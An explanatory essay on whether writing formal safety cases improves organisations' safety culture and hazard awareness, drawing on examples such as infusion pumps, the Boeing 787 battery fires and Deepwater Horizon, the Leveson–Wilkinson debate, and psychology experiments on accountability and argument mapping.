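# The effect of formal safety cases on safety culture and safety awareness

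## What a safety case is, and what safety culture and awareness mean

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation legally responsible for the hazard, known as the duty holder, writes the case, and a regulator, an auditor or an internal team reviews it. British nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft have all needed one at some time, and some AI developers have begun to write them.

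Supporters of safety cases believe that engineers who have to explain why a system is safe come to understand its hazards better, and that managers who have to endorse the explanation take safety more seriously. Critics reply that companies learn to produce the paperwork without changing how they work, and become more confident than they should be. The dispute is about safety awareness and safety culture, but people use both terms loosely, as they do "safety case".

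### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into four parts. The objective is the safety standard the system must meet. The argument is the set of claims that, if true, would show that the system meets that standard. The evidence is whatever supports those claims, such as test results or operating records. The scope is the conditions under which the argument holds, including the version of the system, who is using it and which safeguards are in place. The writer bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer should presume the system unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

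One example is the infusion pump, a bedside machine that delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania (2012) cited 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls from 2005 to 2009. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). The accompanying Federal Register notice (2014) describes including a safety case in a manufacturer's submission as "one method of improving the safety" of pumps, which is a causal claim.

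Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, worked out part of a case for an imaginary pump. One branch of it, slightly simplified, runs like this:

- The pump is safe for use on patients.
  - It is safe against underinfusion, the delivery of too little drug. (Possible causes: a flat battery, a blocked line, faulty calibration.)
    - A flat battery is an acceptable risk, because a caregiver gets a warning in time to plug the pump in.
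      - On battery power, the alarm starts between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. Evidence: timed tests, and an analysis of the algorithm that estimates the remaining charge.
      - Ten minutes is long enough for a caregiver to reach the pump in the wards that will use it.
      - Staff in those wards can hear the alarm and recognise it.
  - It is safe against overinfusion, and so on.

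The safety case also has to justify its evidence. Old batteries drain faster than new ones, and a pump under heavy load drains any battery faster, so the tests are weak evidence unless they covered batteries of different ages and a range of loads. The claims about the wards need different evidence, because a bench test cannot measure how long a busy nurse takes to cross a ward. An alarm that starts too early is also a hazard, because staff may learn to ignore it.

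*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a second pump example with a clearer objective and scope. Its top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and Hawkins defines each term. "The pump" means the device described in the design document, as the maker ships it. "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide. "Adequately safe" means that the maker has reduced the risk from every hazard to a level as low as reasonably practicable. Under this UK legal test, risk reduction must continue until the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

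Hawkins then has the writers attack their own argument, layer by layer. The pump that leaves the factory may differ from the design document. Hospital staff may use it in ways the guide doesn't cover. The list of hazards may be incomplete. In his example, a report has come in of allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard nobody had listed, so the writers have to add it and deal with it. Hawkins says that in most organisations only reviewers challenge the argument this way, and only once the case is complete.

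A checklist, by contrast, might have an entry for a battery alarm, which the maker could tick. A folder of test results would show that the alarm went off on time. But someone who read both would still not know whether ten minutes is enough, or what harm the alarm is there to prevent. Weinstock and Goodenough compare the situation to a trial. A jury that sees fingerprints but hears no argument cannot tell how they bear on the defendant, and it has every reason to doubt an argument made without evidence. According to Buhl and colleagues, a checklist records that the developer followed good practice, whereas a safety case has to explain why the result is safe enough.

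The term "safety case" also has a broader meaning, which causes some trouble for research. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), applies the term to the whole set of documents a duty holder uses to demonstrate safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* that no firm boundary separates a safety case from the other safety work around it, and ask whether a simulation of hazards is part of the case or only feeds into it. An engineer who credits "the safety case" with a discovery may therefore be crediting a hazard analysis that the company would have done anyway.

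### A short history

The safety case began in the British nuclear industry after a reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the first requirement for one to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965. In the early 1970s the nuclear inspectorate stopped construction at Hartlepool because one inspector disliked the boiler design, and the redesign took nearly 18 months, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The national electricity company, worried about more late demands, began to make its safety argument before building, in what became the pre-construction safety report. Other industries followed after disasters: chemicals after Flixborough (1974) and Seveso (1976), offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform fire (1988), and the railways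 after the King's Cross fire (1987) and the Clapham crash (1988). Safety case regulations for the railways came in 1994, together with privatisation, and in 1996 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment.

The theory of safety cases came after the practice. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, took up the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 account of informal argument. In his account, a claim rests on data, a "warrant" is the reason the data support the claim, and a "rebuttal" is a set of circumstances in which the claim would fail. The York group turned this into the Goal Structuring Notation, and Adelard turned it into Claims, Argument, Evidence. Both show an argument as a diagram in which a reader can trace each claim to its support. Neither the practice nor the theory rested on proof that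 safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six industries and found that each had adopted safety cases because stating one's safety reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it unstated.

### Awareness, climate and culture

Safety awareness is what people in an organisation know and notice about their system's hazards and the controls on those hazards. For example, a nurse who knows that an old battery gives less warning before it runs out has more safety awareness than one who does not.

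Safety climate is how employees perceive safety at a given time. The US National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter from a study of offshore oil and gas, says that employees form this perception largely by watching what managers do when safety and production conflict.

Safety culture goes deeper and changes more slowly. A definition written in 1993 by a study group of the UK's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations is still widely used. The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's page *Safety Culture Working Group* gives it in a lightly adapted form, in which culture results from "individual and group values, attitudes, perceptions, competencies, and patterns of behaviour". Together these determine how committed an organisation is to managing safety, in what style it does so, and how well. In *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation*, a literature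 review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Key, Hu and colleagues (2023) borrow earlier researchers' analogy that culture is to climate as personality is to mood.

Awareness is part of culture under the 1993 definition, which includes perceptions and competencies, but it can rise without the rest of the culture changing. Suppose the engineers who write the pump's safety case discover that their company tested the alarm only with new batteries. They record the gap, and soon the whole team knows about it. But the delivery date is close, so the managers ship the pump and promise to run the tests later, as they did with the previous model. The team's awareness has risen without a change in the culture. The climate may even have worsened. The National Academies note that employees who see safety give way to production conclude that it has low priority, and these engineers didn't know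 about the gap until they wrote the safety case.

### How researchers measure them

Climate is the easiest to measure because it consists of perceptions, which a questionnaire can collect. The psychologist Dov Zohar published the first well-known questionnaire in 1980, with 40 items answered by employees of 20 industrial organisations. Employees of the same organisation tended to agree with one another, and their scores matched experienced safety inspectors' ratings. Key and colleagues cite reviews in which later questionnaires had anywhere from 11 to 300 items, sorted under 2 to 19 headings, so two studies that both report an improvement in "safety culture" may have measured different things.

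Questionnaires rely on self-report, and people read the same question differently. They may be unwilling to criticise their employer, or unable to describe assumptions so familiar that they no longer notice them. Scores also depend on who answers, as senior executives consistently rate their organisation's safety culture higher than front-line staff do. Relatively few researchers check whether their scores predict anything. Key and colleagues found such a check in 32% of the studies in their review, against 17% in an earlier review. However, meta-analyses that the National Academies cite link better scores to safer behaviour and fewer accidents, and offshore studies link them to fewer gas and oil leaks. These are mostly correlations, so they don't show whether raising a company's score would reduce its accidents.

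To study culture itself, researchers add interviews, direct observation of work and reviews of past incidents. However, interviews reach few people, observers can disturb the work they watch, and serious incidents are too rare to show a trend. Counts of the hazards that employees report are easy to collect but can be misread. When an organisation with a good culture opens a reporting scheme, it receives many reports at first because people are willing to speak, and the number may fall later as managers fix the problems.

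Measuring safety awareness requires testing what people know. A researcher could ask staff to name the hazards of their system and the controls on each, then compare their answers with an independent analysis. Asking people whether they feel better informed is much easier, but this only records their impression, and someone who has just spent months on a safety case has a motive to believe the time was well spent.

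### The chain from requirement to fewer accidents

The argument for using safety cases to change organisations depends on a causal chain. A requirement leads an organisation to write a safety case, and writing it makes people more aware of hazards. That awareness changes their decisions and, with repetition, their habits, and these changes prevent accidents.

Habli and colleagues sketch a test of such a chain for aircraft software. The hypothesis is that writing a structured argument helps engineers better understand and control how software failures contribute to hazards, and that the software then causes fewer safety events over five years of operation. Surveys, interviews and observation would assess the engineers' understanding and control, and incident reports would track the safety events. The design also includes two alternatives to the structured argument, a detailed hazard log and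 the standard paperwork for certifying aircraft software, because either might produce the same understanding. This seems the right comparison, because few companies would do nothing about safety if they had no safety case to write, and the hours spent on one are taken from other safety work.

Any step in this chain can fail. A company may hire consultants to write the document, so that its own staff learn nothing. Sujan and colleagues raise this danger for the petrochemical industry. The writing may also start after the design is final, when awareness can no longer change much. Safety culture may also affect the quality of the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists it among the things an organisation needs to produce a good one. If companies with good safety cases also have good cultures, the culture may well have come first.

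Even if culture improves after an organisation starts to write safety cases, the writing may not be the reason, because three possible causes usually arrive together. The first is the legal requirement, which makes a particular organisation answerable for the hazard and can free money and staff. Sujan and colleagues suggest that the British rail rules may have made companies commit resources to working together, which they could have done without writing a safety argument. The second is the act of writing, the only one of the three that involves setting out claims and looking for the evidence. The third is outside review, which can affect people before it happens. Habli and colleagues give an example of what research might find: a safety case works only when its writers expect a regulator to examine it rigorously.

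To separate the effect of writing a safety case from the effects of regulation and review, a study would need organisations that write safety cases nobody requires or checks. The opposite arrangement exists in civil aircraft manufacturing, where companies work under strict rules and close review but do not need a safety case for certification. That industry has a very low accident rate.

The nuclear inspectorate's history shows how hard it can be to separate the three causes. In the 1980s the public inquiry into a new reactor at Sizewell decided to scrutinise the inspectorate as well as the design. At the inspectorate's fortieth anniversary conference, the chief inspector, Laurence Williams, said that "the requirement to explain what we did and why we did it" had considerably advanced the way it made decisions, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Williams was judging his own organisation's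 progress. He also credited both the requirement and the explaining, which happened while a public inquiry was examining the inspectorate's answers.

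## Theories of how writing a safety case could help or harm

Defenders and critics of safety cases both make claims about what happens inside an organisation while it writes one. Each claim implies something a researcher could look for.

### How writing one could help

The best-known claim is that writing out an argument exposes its assumptions. In an example from Hawkins, an engineer may believe for years that a component rarely fails, without asking why. To use that belief in a safety case, the engineer has to find evidence for it, and that evidence may be valid only if someone services the component on schedule. Once this assumption is written down, somebody can check the maintenance records, and if there are none, the team has found a gap.

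*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses two battery failures on Boeing 787 airliners in January 2013 as a case study. In each, a short circuit in one cell of a lithium-ion battery caused overheating that spread to the cells beside it. US investigators found that the safety analysis had assumed overheating would not spread, without stating or justifying the assumption. A written argument would have included this assumption as a claim, and a reader could have asked for the evidence.

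If writing has this effect, researchers should find design changes, extra tests and new entries in the list of hazards that were made during the writing and prompted by a particular gap. Habli and colleagues suggest that manual drafting, which many researchers treat as a weakness and want to automate, may be how engineers come to understand their system. If so, researchers should also find that when a company lets software generate the argument, the document is equally good but the engineers learn much less.

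Safety cases also shift the work of thinking about hazards from the regulator to the company. Under detailed rules, a company can answer that it complied, and any hazard the rules overlook is in effect the regulator's problem. Under a safety case regime, the company, as duty holder, chooses the safety argument and has to defend it. A company that took this seriously would deal with hazards that no rule mentions, without waiting for an inspector to ask. Its senior managers could explain the main hazards themselves. If they had to rely on the safety department to do so, the company would have taken on the responsibility formally but not in practice.

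Writing a safety argument may make specialists talk to one another, because it needs knowledge from several departments. For example, engineers know when a pump's alarm starts, but only ward staff know whether a nurse will hear it. GS Yuasa, which made the 787's battery, knew lithium batteries well but knew much less about aircraft. It tested whether overheating would spread by driving a steel nail through a cell, but it did not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature or in a rig that fully matched the installation on the aircraft. If safety cases bring specialists together, meeting records should show one group correcting another and then changing its own plans too. Habli and colleagues suggest that very formal notation could spoil this effect by making it harder for the groups to communicate.

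People may also work more carefully because they expect someone to check their work, an idea psychologists have tested in experiments on accountability. The improvement would then begin before the review. It would be largest where reviewers were known for rejecting weak work, and small where they could not reject it. Koopman, in *Independence and Safety*, imagines an assessor who must decide whether a driverless taxi is safe enough for public roads. The assessor works for the head of engineering, who gets a large bonus if the approval comes on time and has promised to fire anyone who withholds it. Writers who know their reviewer is in this position have little reason to do more than the minimum.

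### How it could do harm

People whose task is to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. This is a form of motivated reasoning, in which people seek and weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they already want. Rae and Alexander point out that a bad test result always has two possible explanations, a fault in the system or a fault in the test. A team that expects the system to be safe will tend to blame the test.

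They give the example of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. The crew was testing whether the cement barrier in the well would hold back oil and gas, and pressure rose in the drill pipe when it should have stayed flat. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which the surrounding pipe supposedly squeezed the fluid inside. It then ran the test through a different pipe and accepted the result, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out and 11 people died.

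The crew, though, was testing a well, not writing a safety case. Motivated reasoning can affect any safety work, so the critics need to show that safety cases make it worse. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says research has shown that producing an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible. Some practitioners disagree. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion on a system safety mailing list, one contributor reported that the assessors he knew worked the same way with or without safety cases, and that some companies submitted the same material under both systems. White (2014), who had written several safety cases, agreed in the same discussion that writers set out to argue for safety, but said they can claim only what the evidence supports. This is true, but writers still choose which evidence to look for. Bias of this kind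 would lead teams to repeat or reinterpret bad results far more often than good ones.

A safety case can also be written too late to help. Once a design is finished, a newly discovered hazard means delay, expense and embarrassment, so people have little reason to look for one. Rae and Alexander note that companies commonly write safety cases for equipment already in service. Official approval can further discourage challenges. On the 787, all the parties had agreed in advance how to do the safety analysis, so anyone who challenged the result would have had to say that the agreed method was inadequate.

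The wrong people may also write the safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan, listed the faults of the military's safety cases in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017). They included routine outsourcing to industry, too little input from operators, and documents that ended up as "shelf-ware".

Outsourcing a risk assessment can leave nobody with knowledge of the risks, as an Australian programme shows. In 2009 the government began to subsidise home insulation as an economic stimulus, and it hired consultants to help assess the risks. Industry representatives had already warned officials that installers could be electrocuted. The risk workshops seem to have pushed such concerns aside, and the final list of risks left out training and workplace safety. Four installers died, three of them by electrocution. The consultants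 later told a Royal Commission that they had only run the process and that officials had supplied the risks. The officials replied that they had hired the consultants as the experts. Rae and Alexander conclude that the assessment destroyed awareness the officials already had. A researcher could look for this problem in a safety case by checking who wrote it and what the company could still change at the time, then asking the people who run the system to name its hazards.

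Even a good safety case takes time and money, probably from other safety work. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrate on administration and on demonstrating safety, struggle to influence physical conditions, and often cannot say what their tasks are for. The study does not show that safety cases cause this. A drop in inspections, tests or site visits as the deadline for a safety case approached would be stronger evidence.

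Finally, accepting a safety case may leave everyone more confident without telling them anything new. Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for any safety activity that gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. On the 787, GS Yuasa concluded that a short circuit would stay within one battery cell. It based this on about 14,000 similar cells in service without trouble and only one properly documented nail test. Thales, which designed the subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. Each endorsement made the conclusion look more secure without adding evidence. The final assessment rated smoke from a battery cell as extremely unlikely, yet both failures came within the aircraft type's first 52,000 flight hours.

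False confidence would show in how people respond to later warnings. In 2003, NASA managers had to judge whether a piece of foam had dangerously damaged the space shuttle Columbia during launch. A review before the previous mission had concluded that foam strikes did not threaten a flight. Many of the people involved had taken part in that review, so they would have had to contradict themselves to call the new strike dangerous.

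Rae and Alexander picked four well-documented failures, studied them in hindsight, and present their list of causes cautiously, as hypotheses. Their method cannot show how often safety work goes wrong in this way. They propose studying projects that have had no accident and counting how often a safety activity changes a design or how people operate it.

### Documents whose purpose is to reassure

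So far, false confidence looks like an accidental by-product of safety work. Some sociologists think that reassurance is much of the point.

In *Mission Improbable*, Lee Clarke studies official plans for nuclear meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear attack. He calls them "fantasy documents" because they have no chance of succeeding but serve organisations and the public as symbols of control. Guillén's (2001) review of the book adds that organisations use such planning to persuade outside groups that they can cope with an emergency.

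The accounting scholar Michael Power is known for a similar argument about audits. In the same line of work, the Risk&Regulation article *Artefacts of risk management* discusses documents such as risk registers, which list an organisation's risks and what it is doing about them. A register helps people manage risks, but also lets the organisation prove afterwards that it managed them. The article examines when providing this proof starts to distract people from managing the risks, so that accountability ends up "crowding out" performance.

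*Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) observes that some safety documents allow work to begin when something, such as a contract, would otherwise prevent it. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) goes further and describes safety work as mainly a performance, though one that may also help to prevent injuries.

One theory is that safety case regimes can lead to paper compliance, which means producing the document without changing how the system is designed or run. A company needs the reviewer's acceptance before it can operate, and it gets the same permission whether or not anyone learned from writing the safety case. Paper compliance can therefore happen without dishonesty, because busy people may stop working on the safety case once it is accepted. A sign of this would be a document that stays the same for years while the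 plant changes, and that nobody on shift opens.

Clarke studied plans for catastrophes that nobody can properly rehearse, whereas anyone can test an infusion pump's low-battery alarm with a stopwatch and an old battery. His theory therefore seems most worrying for systems with little operating history and few realistic tests, because a reader cannot easily tell a sound argument from one that is merely reassuring.

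### Leveson's critique and Wilkinson's reply

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made the best-known argument against safety cases while Americans were debating whether to require them for offshore oil. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) limits the term to an argument for why a system is safe, so her criticism does not cover every document that companies file under the name. Peter Wilkinson replied in December 2011 and revised his reply in 2014. He was then advising the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, on Deepwater Horizon. He also had a stake in the debate, because he had helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime and had been the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator.

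Leveson starts from the premise that it is hard to provide evidence that something is safe. Wilkinson agrees, but says that detailed rules have the same weakness, because they amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe.

She then argues that people who set out to prove safety will suffer from confirmation bias, collecting the evidence that supports them and overlooking the rest. Wilkinson accepts that this is important, but he answers that British and Australian regulators challenge each safety case rigorously, and he complains that she says too little about them. He adds that these regulators seem to have had higher status and pay than American ones, at least in the past. However, this defence makes the value of a safety case depend heavily on who reviews it, and it doesn't help much in an industry without a strong regulator.

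Leveson also complains that companies write safety cases after the fact and treat them as paperwork. Her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* criticize certification more generally for starting safety work too late and aiming it at compliance. Her *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, published by the MIT Energy Initiative, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that the system is safe and do little to make it so. Habli and colleagues take confirmation bias seriously but reject the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. Wilkinson says that experienced regulators know about these problems and have mostly dealt with them. He thinks Leveson relies too much on the example of the Nimrod, whose safety case was seriously flawed.

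Leveson also distrusts the idea's origins, because in the United States the companies seeking certification often pressed for goal-based regulation instead of detailed rules. Wilkinson replies that the British offshore requirement came from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, and that companies did not find it cheap or easy to meet. Cullen also recommended keeping some detailed rules.

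The premise that drew most attention was Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. She drew a comparison with American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson says that she gives no source for the claim and that the published North Sea figures do not support it. But the figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they can't show whether it reduced accidents. His objection to the submarine comparison is stronger. One organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, whereas many companies run offshore rigs and platforms that differ in design and risk, so a single set of rules is much harder to write for them.

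Wilkinson and Leveson largely agree that evidence is lacking. Wilkinson concedes that few rigorous studies exist and that it is hard to prove a safety case prevented an accident. Major accidents are rare, many other things affect them, and ordinary injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. He wishes Leveson had quoted more from a 2003 literature review by Vectra, a consultancy. The review found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. For some organisations, writing a safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. The findings on safety culture were mixed but generally positive. However, the review covered perceived benefits, so it cannot provide the missing measurements.

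### Proposed remedies

Haddon-Cave's inquiry recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" to remind writers that their job is to manage danger and not to assume safety. Rae and Alexander think renaming a common practice would cause confusion, but they agree the writers' intent matters.

Hawkins's remedy, as in his pump example, is to have the writers challenge their own argument at every stage. A challenge may be evidence that a claim is false or a reason to doubt that its support is enough. The writers could then show that the challenge is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give further grounds for confidence, state what operators must do, or set up monitoring. They would keep a record of each challenge even after answering it, so that later readers could follow the reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) similarly propose that developers look hard for "defeaters", meaning doubts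 that could undermine the case, and record how they resolved each one.

This would give motivated writers a reason to look for bad news, but there is little evidence that it works. Hawkins's pump is simplified and imaginary, and Hawkins, Habli and Alexander write in their article that an example of this kind has explanatory value "but no external validity". Writers could also fill the record with weak challenges they already know how to answer, which would add more paperwork. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* lists cultural change among the ways to avoid bias, which is another hint that a good culture may have to come first.

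### Comparing rival accounts

Habli and colleagues argue that instead of asking whether safety cases work, researchers should write down two or more rival accounts of what safety cases do, including unfavourable ones, and look for observations that would distinguish between them. A typical experiment tests the assumption that a treatment does nothing. Researchers would learn less from that, because a safety case almost certainly does something. At the very least it costs money, and many engineers come away thinking well of it.

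To explain how writing a safety case affects safety culture, researchers need a process theory as well as a variance theory. A variance theory relates one quantity to another, for example by predicting that engineers who write safety cases will know more about risk. Most existing claims take this form, including the seven benefits that Rinehart and colleagues collected from the literature. A process theory describes the steps that produce the change. Variance theories might be enough if researchers could run a great many trials, but no company is likely to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. A process theory identifies steps that researchers can check within a single project.

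The effects of writing a safety case might also differ from one project to another. Habli and colleagues think it plausible that a clearer, more rigorous argument would do very little for the software that controls a piloted airliner's wheel brakes, but would reduce accidents and other safety events with newer, less familiar software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. The people involved may matter as well. In one of the hypothetical findings that Habli and colleagues invented, the contradictions that safety case writers discover change the design engineers' minds, but how much depends on whether the engineers respect the writers.

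After a company writes its first safety case, its engineers may say that they understand their system better. The writing may have exposed gaps in their knowledge, or the finished document may merely have reassured them. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by testing what the engineers know about the hazards and checking whether anyone had changed the design. Habli and colleagues would prefer controlled experiments, but they admit that a full study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. They consider case studies in real companies more practical.

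## Experiments on justification and explicit argument

No published controlled experiment appears to have tested whether writing a safety case changes an organisation's safety culture. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" and list the lack of controlled studies among the obstacles to improving it. The main study they found, by Rinehart and colleagues, draws only on earlier literature and interviewees' accounts of their own work.

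It should be possible to test the effect of a safety case in a field experiment, though nobody seems to have done so. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) describes a field experiment in health care. The programme used "safety agents" and ran activities at several levels of the organisation, and both safety climate and safety behaviour improved significantly. The OECD has run experiments on elements of safety culture in the energy sector, but these were part of surveys in which people responded to short scenarios.

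The closest evidence comes from experiments on smaller tasks that resemble parts of writing a safety case, such as justifying a judgement to someone else or looking for flaws in an argument.

### Expecting to justify a judgement

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychological research on people who expect to explain themselves to others. This expectation can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. People are most likely to examine their thinking if, before forming an opinion, they learn that they will have to explain it to an audience. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and sound reasoning, and if people don't know its views.

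In Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), participants read the evidence in a criminal case, in different orders, and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Those who learned before reading that they would have to justify it did not. But participants who learned this only after reading were as biased as those who never had to justify anything. Expecting to justify a verdict seems to have changed how people took in the evidence, rather than helping them correct an impression they had already formed.

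In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked participants for their thoughts on controversial political issues and varied what they knew about their audience. Participants who knew the audience's opinion tended to move towards it, which is the easiest way to avoid criticism. Those who did not know it had to prepare for objections from any direction, and they considered more sides of the issue. Participants who had already stated a position spent most of their effort defending it.

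Professionals can behave in a similar way. *Do the Right Thing* used staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable could lead them to emphasise whatever information was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

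A safety case mostly makes its writer answer for their reasoning, because the accident it concerns may never happen. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour it, but also points out blind spots in that research. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in relatively simple tasks, where each cue counted separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depended on another.

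For an infusion pump, a simple task might be to estimate how much warning time a battery loses with each year of age. A harder task would be to notice that an old battery is safe in most wards but fails suddenly under a heavy load. If the result carries over to engineers, having to explain their reasoning would help them least with hazards that arise from combinations of factors, which are often the ones that surprise people.

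### Mapping an argument and attacking it

While accountability experiments vary who will read a person's judgement, argument-mapping experiments have people work out the judgement by drawing claims and reasons as a diagram, much as safety engineers do.

The best-known field study is *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018). University students spent a 12-week seminar turning passages of philosophy into diagrams, with weekly feedback. They improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group on the logical reasoning questions of the US law school admission test. Markers who did not know which group had written each essay also rated the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher. These are large effects for teaching. However, the researchers did not assign students to the groups at random, so the seminar students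 may have been more motivated. They also got far more practice and individual feedback than most engineers do, and they analysed other people's arguments, in which they had no stake.

Smaller studies had more mixed results. *On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (2023) reports that argument graphs helped 25 participants interpret arguments overall, especially on unfamiliar topics. In *text vs graphs in argument analysis*, 20 people analysed political debates with text and graph editors, and each format had advantages.

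A diagram can represent a one-sided argument as clearly as a fair one, so some researchers have tried to change what people look for. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty research on whether it deters murder. People in such studies usually find flaws in the research they dislike. Asking participants to be fair and unbiased made no real difference. The bias largely disappeared when they had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had been the opposite.

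BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical products, tried something similar with real safety cases (Hobbs, 2019, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*). The company had written safety cases for the operating system in six years between 2010 and 2016, and all of them had satisfied the auditors. In 2018 it asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, and then to eliminate as many of their own doubts as they could. They could doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the link between the two. This exposed more than 20 problems that the earlier safety cases had missed. The company fixed some immediately and sent the certification body 13 requests for time to fix others.

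In one example, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic error check whenever they submitted code for review. In earlier years the safety team had asked the programmers whether they followed this rule. They said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. In 2018 the team asked whether they could think of any time someone had not followed it. Some programmers then said that people did not always publish new results after revising their code. This had worried them for some time, but it had seemed too minor to report.

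Hobbs was describing his own employer, and the company had no comparison group. The 2018 team could also build on six earlier safety cases, and a fresh look might have found some of the problems regardless of the method. Still, the team counted actual faults, which is better evidence than engineers' impressions of having learned something. The result is also evidence against ordinary safety cases, because QNX had written them repeatedly, with professional care and outside auditors, without uncovering what some of its own programmers already knew.

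### Tests of safety arguments themselves

Few experiments have used safety arguments as material. Hobbs tested whether a safety case's notation influences the structure of its argument. He later cited the experiment as "some evidence" that the Goal Structuring Notation, the York group's diagram format, leads to confirmation bias.

Researchers have done more work on how well people understand descriptions of security risks, which are a rough substitute for safety arguments. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) gave two groups diagrams with notes on risk, written for one group and graphical for the other. Both groups understood the diagrams equally well, but the group with graphical notes spent on average 23% less time per task. *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* reports experiments in which master's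 students did better with tables than with diagrams made of icons. These results give little reason to think that drawing a safety argument makes it much easier to understand. The participants were also only reading the material, whereas the main claim for safety cases is that people learn by writing them.

Review can improve a safety case only if reviewers notice its flaws. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two members of their team read three real safety cases and mark any faulty reasoning. The two readers found 45 flaws, 29 of them in the safety case for a plan to let aircraft in European airspace fly with less vertical distance between them. One of its claims was that there was enough evidence for the design of flight crew training, but three of the four reasons given were only that someone had specified various parts of the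 training.

One reviewer found 15 of the 29 flaws and the other found 18, so they had only four in common. Each marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but not the same two. The disagreement looks worse than it was, because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated error after the first few times. Even so, a writer who expects only one reader could reasonably hope that many weak points will go unnoticed. The study was not a controlled experiment, and nobody knows how many flaws both reviewers missed. To find out, researchers would have to plant flaws in a safety case and count how many the reviewers caught.

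Some researchers want to write safety arguments in symbolic logic so that a computer can check them. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers on the idea and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. A computer can check the form of an argument but not what its words refer to. In Graydon's example, a program "proves" that the Desert Bank is next to a river from the premise that banks are next to rivers. None of the kinds of flaw that Greenwell and colleagues found was strictly one of logical form. Graydon proposes experiments that would time volunteers as they review arguments, count the errors of form they miss, and compare how well managers and engineers understand a formal version and a plain one.

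Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, later turned broad claims about safety cases into hypotheses that researchers could test. Habli and colleagues give the general form, which is that a particular form of argument produces more or better value, of a stated kind, for a stated person than some alternative does. For the pump, one might predict that a safety case with recorded doubts gives design engineers better knowledge of battery hazards than a hazard log does. To write such a hypothesis, the researcher must name a rival method and decide who is supposed to benefit.

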